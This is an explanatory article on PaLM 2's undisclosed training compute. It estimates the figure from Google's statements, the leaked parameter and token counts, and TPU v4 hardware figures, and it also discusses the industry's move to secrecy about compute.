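# PaLM 2's training on Google TPU v4 and its undisclosed compute

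## What Google said about PaLM 2's training and what it withheld

PaLM 2 is a family of large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Google announced it on 10 May 2023 at Google I/O, its annual developer conference. It succeeded PaLM (Pathways Language Model), which dates from April 2022, and the Gemini models began replacing it in December 2023. *Introducing PaLM 2*, the company's launch post by Zoubin Ghahramani (2023), lists four sizes, from smallest to largest: Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn. Gecko is light enough to run on a phone.

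Google immediately used the models in more than 25 products and features, including Bard, a chatbot intended to compete with ChatGPT, and writing aids in Gmail and Google Docs. Specialised versions handled medical questions (Med-PaLM 2) and computer security (Sec-PaLM). Two weeks after the launch, *Google Research at I/O 2023* (Manyika and Dean, 2023) also listed an experimental form of Google Search and a programming assistant, Codey, and reported that Bard was available in 180 countries. Many people were therefore using PaLM 2 within weeks, although Google had published very little about how much computing went into it.

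### Parameters, tokens and compute

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The number of parameters, written N, is what people usually mean by a model's size. A token is the piece of text, a word or part of one, that the model reads and predicts, and D stands for the number of tokens it processes in training. Training compute, written C, is the total arithmetic that the training takes. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed, and engineers use it to rate chips.)

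Training a model takes some arithmetic for every parameter each token passes through, so compute grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Parameter count alone can therefore be a misleading guide to compute. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists two models of very different sizes that took nearly the same compute to train. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, took 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 325 billion tokens. Google's LaMDA had fewer than half as many parameters, 137 billion, but processed 674 billion tokens and took 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP.

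This is the main reason researchers use compute to measure a model's scale. Compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of training data, and it relates fairly directly to the chips and electricity the developer had to pay for. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) lists compute with data, labour and code among the ingredients that help predict a model's capabilities and risks. But compute measures only input, and better data or a better design can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

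Google does most of this arithmetic on its own chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units). It began using the fourth generation, TPU v4, in production in 2020 and announced it at I/O 2021, according to Google's *AI Timeline*. Google links up to 4,096 of the chips into a supercomputer it calls a pod.

### What Google disclosed

Google said that PaLM 2 ran on TPU v4 and that its developers used JAX, Google's software library for fast numerical computing on such chips. TechCrunch reported on launch day that Google offered no other technical details. The *PaLM 2 Technical Report*, which Google released at the same time, gave some further details, but most of them do not help in estimating compute.

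Google described PaLM 2 as a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, and said it trained the model on a mixture of objectives, or training tasks. Many language models are trained only to predict the next token. A mixture adds other tasks, such as filling in a missing stretch of text. Google compared its mixture to UL2, a published training method that also combines objectives.

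Google also described the training data in broad terms. Epoch AI, a research group that records how developers train AI models, copied the description into its database *Compute-intensive models*. The sources were web documents, books, code, mathematics and conversational data. Google said the corpus was "significantly larger" than PaLM's, with a higher share of languages other than English, but did not give its total size.

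Google's most informative technical disclosure was about compute-optimal scaling, which means balancing a model's size and its number of training tokens to get the lowest error from a fixed compute budget. With the same budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the best balance. They concluded that size and tokens should grow at equal rates, so a model twice as large should be trained on twice as many tokens. Chinchilla, the model they trained to demonstrate this, had about 20 tokens per parameter. PaLM had 1.4, so by this standard it was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

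Google's researchers ran their own scaling tests for PaLM 2 and, like the Chinchilla researchers, found that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) cites the PaLM 2 report as a replication of that result, and Synced's *Google's PaLM 2 Technical Report Details the New Model Family's Research Advances* gives the ratio as roughly 1:1. According to summaries of the report, the test models had compute budgets between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP. Even the top of that range is about 1/250 of the compute used to train PaLM. The tests show which scaling rule Google believed in, but not how much compute it then used for PaLM 2. For example, at 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 200 billion parameters would train on 4 trillion tokens and one with 400 billion would train on 8 trillion. Both follow the rule, but the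 second takes four times the compute.

PaLM 2-L is the largest model in the technical report. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on launch day, Google said the model is "significantly smaller than the largest PaLM model but uses more training compute". This is the most direct statement Google published about the full-size model's compute.

Google got a smaller model than PaLM by using more compute for training, but much of the launch material was about efficiency. The *PaLM 2 Technical Report* describes PaLM 2 in its abstract as "more compute-efficient" than PaLM, and Google promises faster inference (the use of a finished model to answer requests) and a lower serving cost on its *PaLM 2* web page. A smaller model costs less to run for every request, which mattered a great deal to a company about to put one into 25 products.

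### What Google withheld

The technical report includes a model card, a standard summary sheet for an AI model. As Epoch AI quotes it in *Compute-intensive models*, the card mentions small, medium and large variants with different numbers of parameters, but adds that further "details of model size and architecture are withheld from external publication." It lists the compute requirements as "Not reported."

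Thirteen months earlier, Google had disclosed far more about the first PaLM. In the blog post that introduced it, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) gave the model's parameter count and design, the number of chips, and the share of the chips' peak speed achieved in training (57.8%). The accompanying paper gave the token count and the running time.

| | PaLM (April 2022) | PaLM 2 (May 2023) |
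|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 540 billion | Withheld; "significantly smaller" than PaLM |
| Training tokens | 780 billion | Withheld; "significantly larger" corpus |
| Architecture | Dense decoder-only Transformer | Transformer; further details withheld |
| Type of chip | TPU v4 | TPU v4 |
| Number of chips | 6,144, across two pods | Withheld |
| Training time | Published | Withheld |
| Training compute | About 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | "Not reported"; more than PaLM |

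Researchers who used both models could report less about PaLM 2 than about PaLM. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023), a paper on prompting methods, has a paragraph on PaLM in its appendix that includes the model's 780 billion training tokens and two pods of 3,072 chips each. It describes PaLM 2-M, the medium variant, in one sentence, as a Transformer trained on UL2-like objectives with stronger multilingual and reasoning abilities than PaLM.

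In October 2023, Bommasani and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about one leading model each, using PaLM 2 for Google. Google earned a point on one of the seven questions about compute, for disclosing who owned the hardware. It earned none for total compute, the duration of development, the amount of hardware, energy use, carbon emissions or other environmental effects. It also earned none for the size of the model or of its dataset. One significant figure would have been precise enough for a point on compute, size or duration. Google had named the type of chip it used but not the number, and the rules gave no hardware point for that. The team showed every company its scores before publication and let it contest them, so these zeros are unlikely to come from a document the scorers overlooked.

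Google earned points for naming its software frameworks and for describing the architecture, where the scorers accepted any clear description, even an incomplete one. Its omissions were not unusual, since eight of the ten developers did not disclose their model's size and none stated total compute precisely enough for a point. Meta, however, published both the size of Llama 2 and how long it took to develop.

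### Ghahramani's case against parameter counts

According to VentureBeat's *Google opens up about PaLM 2, its new generative AI LLM* (2023), Ghahramani, a vice president at Google DeepMind, declined to give PaLM 2's parameter count when the outlet asked for it at a press briefing. He said that larger is not always better and that the number of parameters is "not really a useful way" to think about what a model can do. In his view, people should judge a model by using it and finding out whether it helps them.

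This is largely right about capability, and PaLM 2 is evidence for it. Google reported that the new models significantly outperformed PaLM on translation, reasoning and text generation, although the largest of them was smaller than PaLM. Ranking the two by parameter count would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

Ghahramani's argument that parameter count is a poor guide to quality is a weak reason for secrecy. Google could have published the number with that caution, as it had published one without the caution a year before. More importantly, the argument gives no reason to withhold compute. The usual complaint about parameter counts is that they ignore how much data a model was trained on, and compute accounts for that. If Ghahramani worried that the public would fix on a misleading figure, total compute was the obvious one to offer instead. Companies also cite competition as a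 reason for secrecy, but he did not do so in the remarks that TechCrunch and VentureBeat reported.

The missing figure also makes one of Google's main technical claims hard to assess. In the passage that Willison reproduced, Google credits PaLM 2's gains to careful data selection and efficient architecture and objectives, and presents them as evidence that scaling up the model is not the only way to improve performance. But PaLM 2-L had more training compute than PaLM as well as better data. If compute rose by 10%, most of the improvement presumably came from the data and design, but if it tripled, the extra compute may account for a good part of the improvement. Google knew how large the increase was, but readers could not find out from the technical report.

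### The limits that the comparison sets

Because PaLM's figures are public, Google's comparison of the two models gives an upper limit for PaLM 2-L's size and a lower limit for its training compute. Google called PaLM 2-L "significantly smaller than the largest PaLM model," which has 540 billion parameters, and said it used "more training compute." *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* puts PaLM's training compute at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly eight times that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

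PaLM 2-L must have been trained on more than PaLM's 780 billion tokens, because it was smaller than PaLM but used more compute, and compute grows with the product of model size and tokens. The minimum number of tokens depends on how much smaller it was. If it had a third fewer parameters, for instance, it would have needed over one and a half times as many tokens, or about 1.2 trillion, just to exceed PaLM's compute. This holds even though Google did not disclose the architecture. If PaLM 2-L activated only some of its parameters for each token, as some models do, each token would have taken less compute, and the model would have needed still more tokens to reach the same total.

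All three limits are one-sided. "Significantly" has no agreed size, and the sentence is consistent with a run of either 3 × 10²⁴ or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google also did not specify in that passage whether "training compute" meant the final run alone or included trial runs and later tuning, a distinction that Bommasani and colleagues required for a point. The limits apply to PaLM 2-L as of May 2023. Google later updated the PaLM 2 models in its products, and it sold them under the animal names, so it is only a natural guess that PaLM 2-L is Unicorn. CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023), published six days after the launch, gave figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which are consistent with the limits on size and tokens.

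## Estimating compute from the leaked parameter and token counts

On 16 May 2023, CNBC published figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens for PaLM 2, taken from internal documents it had seen. The standard approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token gives an estimate of about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times PaLM's training compute. Most of the uncertainty is about what the two figures refer to.

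### The CNBC story

CNBC described the documents but did not publish them, and Google did not comment for the story. Other outlets soon repeated the figures. Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* compared them with PaLM's and suggested that they cast doubt on Google's claims about using a smaller training set. This seems to be a misreading, because Google had called the model smaller and the training corpus "significantly larger", and the leaked figures are consistent with that.

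Google appears never to have confirmed or denied the numbers. More than a year later, *A Reality check of the benefits of LLM in business* (2024) still described PaLM 2's parameter count as undisclosed.

The leaked figures fit the limits set by Google's comparison with PaLM, but this is only modest evidence that they are right, because a wide range of other numbers would also fit.

### Six operations per parameter per token

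The operation-counting method estimates training compute as C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) explains the reasoning.

Most of a Transformer's parameters are weights. To process a token, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters.

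Training also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works back through the layers to find how to change each weight to improve the prediction. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains why this takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. At every layer, the computer calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes roughly as many operations as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The backward pass therefore adds 4N operations per token, for a total of 6N.

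For the two Google models this gives:

- PaLM 2: 6 × 340 billion × 3.6 trillion = 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- PaLM: 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion = 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI records the same PaLM 2 estimate in *Compute-intensive models*, and notes that Google's technical report suggests the same formula.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a Transformer relates each token to others in the passage. In the design that Kaplan and colleagues analysed, attention adds a fraction equal to the passage length divided by twelve times the network's width (how many numbers it uses to represent a token). With passages of 8,000 tokens and a width of 10,000, that is about 7%. The formula gives too high an estimate if N includes the embeddings, a table that converts tokens into numbers, because looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. But embeddings are a small part of a large model. For example,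 Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72.7 billion parameters with them and 70.0 billion without. Both corrections are negligible compared with the uncertainty in N and D.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* presumably used the formula to calculate its compute figures for PaLM, Gopher and LaMDA, because they all equal 6ND to within rounding. PaLM's published compute is therefore not an independent test of the formula.

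### Which model, and how much of it was active

The estimate assumes that both leaked numbers describe PaLM 2-L. Computing gives one parameter count and one token count for "PaLM 2" without specifying a model size. The numbers probably describe the largest model, since 340 billion parameters is 37% below PaLM's 540 billion, which fits Google's phrase "significantly smaller". If the parameter count instead describes a smaller variant, PaLM 2-L would have between 340 and 540 billion parameters, and training it on 3.6 trillion tokens would take up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

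The estimate also assumes that PaLM 2 is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, but uses only a few of them for each token. For such models, Epoch AI's database documentation, *Estimation*, counts only the active experts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise defines N as the number of active parameters.

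Google has not disclosed whether PaLM 2 is dense, but it has said that the model used more training compute than PaLM, which limits how sparse it could be. If only a quarter of the 340 billion parameters were active, training on 3.6 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than PaLM used. To exceed PaLM's compute, at least 117 billion parameters, or about a third, must have been active.

A less extreme possibility is an encoder-decoder Transformer, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output. Each token would then pass through only about half of the parameters, reducing the estimate to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Google's comparison to UL2 does not establish which design PaLM 2 uses, because UL2 works with both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models.

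### Testing the token count on LaMDA

The token count is less certain than the parameter count. The formula needs the number of tokens processed in training, so a passage used twice counts twice. An internal document might instead give the size of the corpus, which may include text the model was never trained on, or the number of words, which is usually lower than the number of tokens. Press coverage can easily confuse these units. Computing, for example, described tokens as "sequential strings of words".

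One figure in CNBC's story can be checked against an earlier Google paper. CNBC reported that LaMDA, Google's earlier conversational model, was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's largest version has 137 billion parameters and that the corpus held 1.56 trillion words, or 2.81 trillion tokens.

With LaMDA's 137 billion parameters and CNBC's 1.5 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Thoppilan and colleagues reported 3.55 × 10²³, about 3.5 times less. They calculated this from the hardware, without using a token count. The training run used 1,024 TPU v3 chips, the generation before TPU v4, for 57.7 days at 56.5% of their peak speed. Even at full speed, those chips could have performed only 6.3 × 10²³ operations in that time, about half of what 1.5 trillion tokens would require. CNBC's figure therefore cannot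 be the number of tokens LaMDA processed in that run.

LaMDA's actual token count is less clear. A training compute of 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP implies about 430 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 674 billion, which would mean CNBC's figure overstates the compute by a factor of only 2.2. An appendix to the LaMDA paper lists 3 million training steps of 256,000 tokens each, or 768 billion tokens, but the chips could have processed that many only by running at their theoretical peak for the whole 57.7 days. I trust the lower end of this range most because the LaMDA paper gives the chips, time and utilization behind it.

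The figure of 1.5 trillion is close to the 1.56 trillion words in the corpus, so it is most likely the corpus's size in words, mislabeled as tokens. If so, it contains two errors that partly cancel. It understates the number of tokens in the corpus by a factor of 1.8, and it counts the whole corpus as training data, although the corpus held roughly four to six times as many tokens as the model was trained on.

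### Applying the same errors to PaLM 2

CNBC's figure for PaLM 2 may not contain the same error. The figure it gives for PaLM, 780 billion tokens, is the correct number of tokens processed. Google also trained LaMDA before the Chinchilla result, when developers commonly used far less text per parameter, and it had more reason to use most of its corpus for PaLM 2 than for LaMDA. Still, it is worth checking how each of the two errors would change the compute estimate.

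If the 3.6 trillion figure counts words rather than tokens, the estimate is too low. Epoch AI usually assumes 0.75 words per token, which would give 4.8 trillion tokens. LaMDA's ratio of 1.8 tokens per word would give 6.5 trillion tokens and raise the compute estimate to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If 3.6 trillion is the size of the corpus in tokens, the estimate could be too high, but Google's comparison with PaLM again limits by how much. A dense model with 340 billion parameters must process at least 1.24 trillion tokens to use more compute than PaLM. If the estimate were 3.5 times too high, the larger of the two factors estimated for LaMDA, PaLM 2 would have used 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which contradicts Google's statement. A factor of 2.2 would give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is consistent with it. Training could also have used the corpus more than once, which would raise the figure.

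| Meaning of "3.6 trillion" | Tokens processed | Compute at 340 billion parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus tokens, read in part | At least 1.24 trillion | At least 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | At least 3.6 |
| Tokens processed | 3.6 trillion | 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10.6 |
| Words, at 0.75 words per token | 4.8 trillion | 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 14 |
| Words, at LaMDA's ratio | 6.5 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 19 |
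| Corpus tokens, read twice | 7.2 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 21 |

### Whether the leaked model is compute-optimal

Google credited PaLM 2's abilities partly to compute-optimal scaling, so the leaked parameter and token counts should be close to a compute-optimal ratio. They imply 10.6 tokens per parameter, far more than PaLM's 1.4 but only about half of Chinchilla's 20. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could train a model with 247 billion parameters on 4.9 trillion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) also suggests a smaller model. One of its methods pairs 175 billion parameters with a budget of 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 280 billion with 1.2 × 10²⁵. The compute implied by the leak falls between these two budgets, but the leaked parameter count is higher than both of theirs.

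Perhaps one of the leaked counts is wrong. Assuming Google used 20 tokens per parameter, if the parameter count is right, the model was trained on 6.8 trillion tokens using 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the token count is right, the model has 180 billion parameters and training took 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the 3.6 trillion figure counts words rather than tokens, converting it at LaMDA's ratio of tokens to words gives 19 tokens per parameter at the leaked parameter count, close to the assumed 20.

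But the ratio is a weak test, because a model's performance changes very little near the best balance. Hoffmann and colleagues described this with a formula for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term with N shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D shrinks as the model is trained on more text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. With compute fixed, a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens, so the N term falls while the D term rises, and near the optimum the two changes almost cancel.

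Besiroglu and colleagues list the constants from the Chinchilla paper as E = 1.693, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285. With these, the predicted loss is 1.851 for the leaked model and 1.848 for the model with 247 billion parameters, a difference of 0.2%. A developer using 20 tokens per parameter could match the leaked model's predicted loss with about 14% less compute. That is a real saving on an expensive run, but Google could easily have accepted the extra expense or failed to notice it.

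The best ratio of tokens to parameters is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants fit the Chinchilla data poorly. Their fits are consistent with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, but one version gives a best ratio of 25.6. Google's scaling rule does not set the ratio either. The best ratio could also differ for PaLM 2 because of its different data, training objectives and tokenizer.

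The direction of the mismatch is slight evidence against the leaked parameter and token counts. Google wanted low serving costs, and a company with that goal would more naturally choose too small a model and train it on extra text than choose too large a model and train it on less.

### Epoch AI's confidence grade

Epoch AI grades its PaLM 2 entry "Likely", meaning it is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of 10 of the recorded one. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The grade applies to the least certain of the compute, parameter count and dataset size. *Compute-intensive models* grades Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which has the same parameter count as the leaked PaLM 2 figure, "Confident" because Nvidia published both its size and its 9 trillion training tokens.

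Taken literally, the grade gives PaLM 2 a range from 7.3 × 10²³ to 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither end is plausible. The bottom is less than a third of PaLM's compute, which Google's comparison rules out. The top is well above Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the flagship of the generation that replaced PaLM 2. Epoch AI uses the grades to sort hundreds of models into broad categories, and did not calculate this range from the evidence about PaLM 2.

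If PaLM 2-L is a dense model with 340 billion parameters, the interpretations of the token count considered here imply between 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or from about a factor of 3 below the central estimate to a factor of 2 above it. The true figure could fall outside this range, mainly because the leaked documents may have been out of date or may have described a different model from the one Google released. The parameter and token counts alone can't rule out either possibility.

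## Checking the estimate against TPU v4 hardware

Researchers can also estimate training compute from how many chips a developer used, how long they ran, and how fast. This method doesn't depend on the leaked parameter and token counts, so it could in principle confirm or refute the estimate of 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For LaMDA, it revealed a wrong token count. But Google has not disclosed how many chips it used for PaLM 2 or for how long, so researchers can only calculate how much chip time the estimate implies and check whether Google had that much available.

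### The TPU v4 pod

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) gives the chip's peak speed as 275 trillion FLOP/s, so a chip-hour (one chip reserved for one hour) provides at most 9.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The peak is the same for 8-bit integers and 16-bit numbers, which removes one source of error from the estimate. On many other chips, the peak depends on how precisely the developer stores each number, which outsiders often have to guess. Nvidia's A100, for example, is twice as fast with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers.

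Google installs the chips in blocks of 64, one block to a rack. Electrical cables connect the chips within a block, and optical fibres connect the blocks through switches that use tiny movable mirrors to redirect light. Sixty-four blocks make a full pod of 4,096 chips, with a combined peak of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. (A pod of Ironwood, Google's 2025 chip, reaches 21.3 × 10¹⁸, according to Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*.)

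Google rarely gives a whole TPU v4 pod to one job. The chips in a training job update the model in step, so they must all be working at once. Each group of four chips depends on a host, an ordinary computer that feeds them data, and a full pod has 1,024 hosts. If each host is available 99% of the time and hosts fail independently, all 1,024 will be up together about 1 time in 30,000. But on average about 54 of the pod's 64 blocks will be fully working, and the mirrors can connect working blocks anywhere in the pod. A job that needs 48 blocks, or 3,072 chips, can therefore nearly always start.

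Google's operating experience fits this. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) found that availability stays high up to about 50 blocks and then falls. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues sampled one day's use of TPU v4 in November 2022, and the largest slices (groups of chips assigned to one job) they listed had 3,072 chips. PaLM used two slices of that size, one in each of two pods, for a total of 6,144 chips. Two such slices would also be a natural choice for PaLM 2, though Google could equally have used three or four.

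### The size of Google's fleet

By 2023 Google had deployed "dozens" of TPU v4 pods, eight of them for Google Cloud customers. Large language models made up 31% of Google's TPU v4 training over 30 days in October 2022, seven months before the PaLM 2 launch.

If "dozens" means at least 24 pods, Google had at least 98,000 chips, or 66,000 without the Cloud pods. Applying the 31% share gives a rough estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 chips training language models at any one time. The true number could be lower, because the fleet may have been smaller in October 2022 than when the paper came out and some chips are always idle or under repair. It could also be higher, because "dozens" could mean many more than 24.

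### The hardware method

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips fall short of that peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI illustrates the method with iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds, a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

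The weakest part of the estimate is the assumed 30% utilization. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30–50%, and it prefers to count operations when it can because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization. The same chips can run a model at very different speeds depending on how engineers set up the job. Jouppi and colleagues describe a test in which a language model on 512 TPU v4 chips ran 2.3 times as fast after a search found a better way to connect the chips and divide the model among them.

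### Calibrating on PaLM

PaLM is the best run to calibrate on, because Google trained it on the same type of chip and published enough for both methods. The PaLM paper reports using 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for 336 hours, as quoted in *Astronomia ex machina*, a review of neural networks in astronomy (Smith and Geach, 2023). That is 8,404,992 chip-hours, which would give 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed. The operation count for PaLM is 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 30% of that peak figure.

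Google reported a utilization of 57.8%, almost twice as high, and Jouppi and colleagues write that PaLM sustained this speed over 50 days. At that utilization, all of PaLM's chip-hours would give 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.9 times the operation count.

Part of the gap comes from recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chips recalculate them when needed. Repeating the entire forward pass would add 2N operations per token to the usual 6N, an increase of a third. The 57.8% is what Google calls hardware FLOPs utilization, which counts this repeated work, while the formula 6ND leaves it out. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* gives PaLM's model FLOPs utilization, which also excludes recomputation, as 46%.

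At 46%, PaLM's chip-hours would still yield 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.5 times the operation count. Lost time accounts for much of the remaining gap. In the passage that Smith and Geach quote, Google notes that its hours include "some downtime and repeated steps". A single failure interrupts the whole job, which resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. The chips must then repeat any steps they completed after that copy was saved.

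At 46% of peak, 6,144 chips would do 3.4 × 10²⁴ useful operations in 50 days. That is a third more than PaLM's training took, even without counting the 336 hours on 3,072 chips. The published utilization must therefore describe PaLM's speed while the job was running normally, even though Jouppi and colleagues report it for a 50-day period.

Google measures lost time through goodput, the share of a job's elapsed time spent on useful new steps. *Gemini* (2023), the report on PaLM 2's successor, compares a new recovery system with those used for PaLM and PaLM 2 and reports that goodput for the largest job rose from 85% to 97%. It does not specify which of the two older models the 85% describes. If it describes PaLM, overall utilization should have been 85% of 46%, or 39%, which would give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

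That is still about 30% above the operation count. Perhaps PaLM ran more slowly for part of its training, or its goodput was below 85%. Even with Google's unusually detailed figures for PaLM, an estimate corrected for both recomputation and goodput would have been noticeably too high.

Such averages still depend on what the developer includes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilization of 21% for steady running and 18% averaged over all the steps the job executed. The second figure is lower because the chips ran slowly for a while after each restart. Both figures exclude recomputation and are below Epoch AI's typical range.

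### The chip time PaLM 2 would have needed

PaLM 2's estimated compute is 2.9 times PaLM's, so Google would have needed about 24 million chip-hours if it used its chips as efficiently as it did for PaLM. At 57.8% of peak, it would have needed about 13 million. The table also includes 39%, which is PaLM's 46% multiplied by a goodput of 85%.

| Utilization over all reserved time | Chip-hours | Days on 6,144 chips | Days on two full pods (8,192 chips) |
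|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, as for PaLM overall | 24 million | 165 | 124 |
| 39% | 19 million | 129 | 96 |
| 57.8% | 13 million | 87 | 65 |

The bottom row is a best case. Google's speed tests on TPU v4 reached 44–56% without recomputation, using at most 2,048 chips and synthetic text. To average 57.8%, PaLM 2's training run would have had to exceed all of those results on a larger machine without losing any time to failures.

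The top row may be too pessimistic, since Google had another year to improve its software and recomputation was an obvious thing to reduce. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), published a month after PaLM's announcement, describes a way to recompute only selected results. On a model with 530 billion parameters, this method and a related memory-saving technique raised training speed by 30% compared with recomputing everything. Hardware utilization was then 57.0% and model utilization 56.0%, so almost none of the work was repeated. PaLM had nearly the same hardware utilization, but far more of its work was repeated. No public evidence shows whether Google used a similar method for PaLM 2, but the middle row seems a better guess than either extreme.

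All of these runs were feasible for Google. The longest would have taken five and a half months, within the 13 months between the announcements of PaLM and PaLM 2. A job on 6,144 chips would have used 20–30% of the 20,000 to 30,000 chips that Google was probably using for language models, which is a large but plausible share for its flagship model. To finish in 50 days, the length of PaLM's main stretch of training, Google would have needed 11,000 to 20,000 chips. The upper end would have used most or all of the language-model capacity in this estimate, so a longer run on fewer chips seems more likely.

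### Why the check cannot settle the figure

Feasibility is a weak test of the estimate because Google had so much hardware. At PaLM's overall efficiency, a run of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the bottom of the range that the leaked parameter count allows, would take 57 days on 6,144 chips. The top of that range, 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take 165 days on twice as many. Even 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the central estimate, would take six full pods about five and a half months. Google had dozens of pods, so it could have made even that enormous commitment.

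Google's later paper *Gemini* calls the training of Gemini Ultra, on TPU v4 chips in several data centres, a "significant increase in scale" over PaLM 2. This suggests that PaLM 2 used well under Ultra's compute, but Google has not published Ultra's compute, so the comparison narrows the upper end of the estimate only a little.

The LaMDA check was much stronger because Thoppilan and colleagues had published both the chip count and the training time. For PaLM 2, either figure alone would add little. A 100-day run, for example, could have used 3,072 chips or 20,000.

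Apart from the total compute itself, the most useful single figure Google could disclose is the number of chip-hours in the final training run. If Google announced 24 million, utilization between 30% and 57.8% would put the compute between 7.2 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a spread of about a factor of 2. The current range spans a factor of 6, and it assumes that PaLM 2 is dense and has 340 billion parameters. An estimate from chip-hours would need neither assumption and would not depend on whether "3.6 trillion" counted words or tokens. A confirmed token count would be less useful, because the number of active parameters would still be in doubt.

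The chips' electricity use would be nearly as informative. Google measured an average of 378.5 watts per TPU v4 chip during PaLM's training, according to the passage that Smith and Geach quote. If PaLM 2 drew the same power per chip, dividing its energy use by that figure would give the chip-hours. At that power, a run of 24 million chip-hours would have used about 9 gigawatt-hours, and a run of 13 million chip-hours would have used about 5 gigawatt-hours.

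## Why developers stopped publishing compute and how later models are estimated

Google withheld PaLM 2's training compute two months after OpenAI withheld GPT-4's. Both companies cited competition, and OpenAI also cited safety. Google has also withheld the compute used to train its Gemini models, so estimates rely on press reports about hardware and, for some models, on benchmark scores alone.

### From open publication to secrecy

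OpenAI set the precedent in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* described GPT-4 as a Transformer trained to predict the next token, but did not disclose the model's size, hardware or training compute. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It planned to share further details with outside advisers who could help it weigh these concerns against the scientific value of publishing more.

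Google had begun to tighten its own publication rules a month earlier. In February, Jeff Dean, the longtime head of Google's AI research, told his staff to hold back their work until Google had turned it into products, according to a May 2023 Washington Post story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Dean had run the department much like a university, and its researchers had published nearly 500 papers since 2019. The Post linked the change to the launch of ChatGPT.

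CNBC reported that El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a senior scientist at Google Research, resigned in the same month over the company's lack of transparency. He left before GPT-4 or PaLM 2 came out, so their missing compute figures cannot have been his reason.

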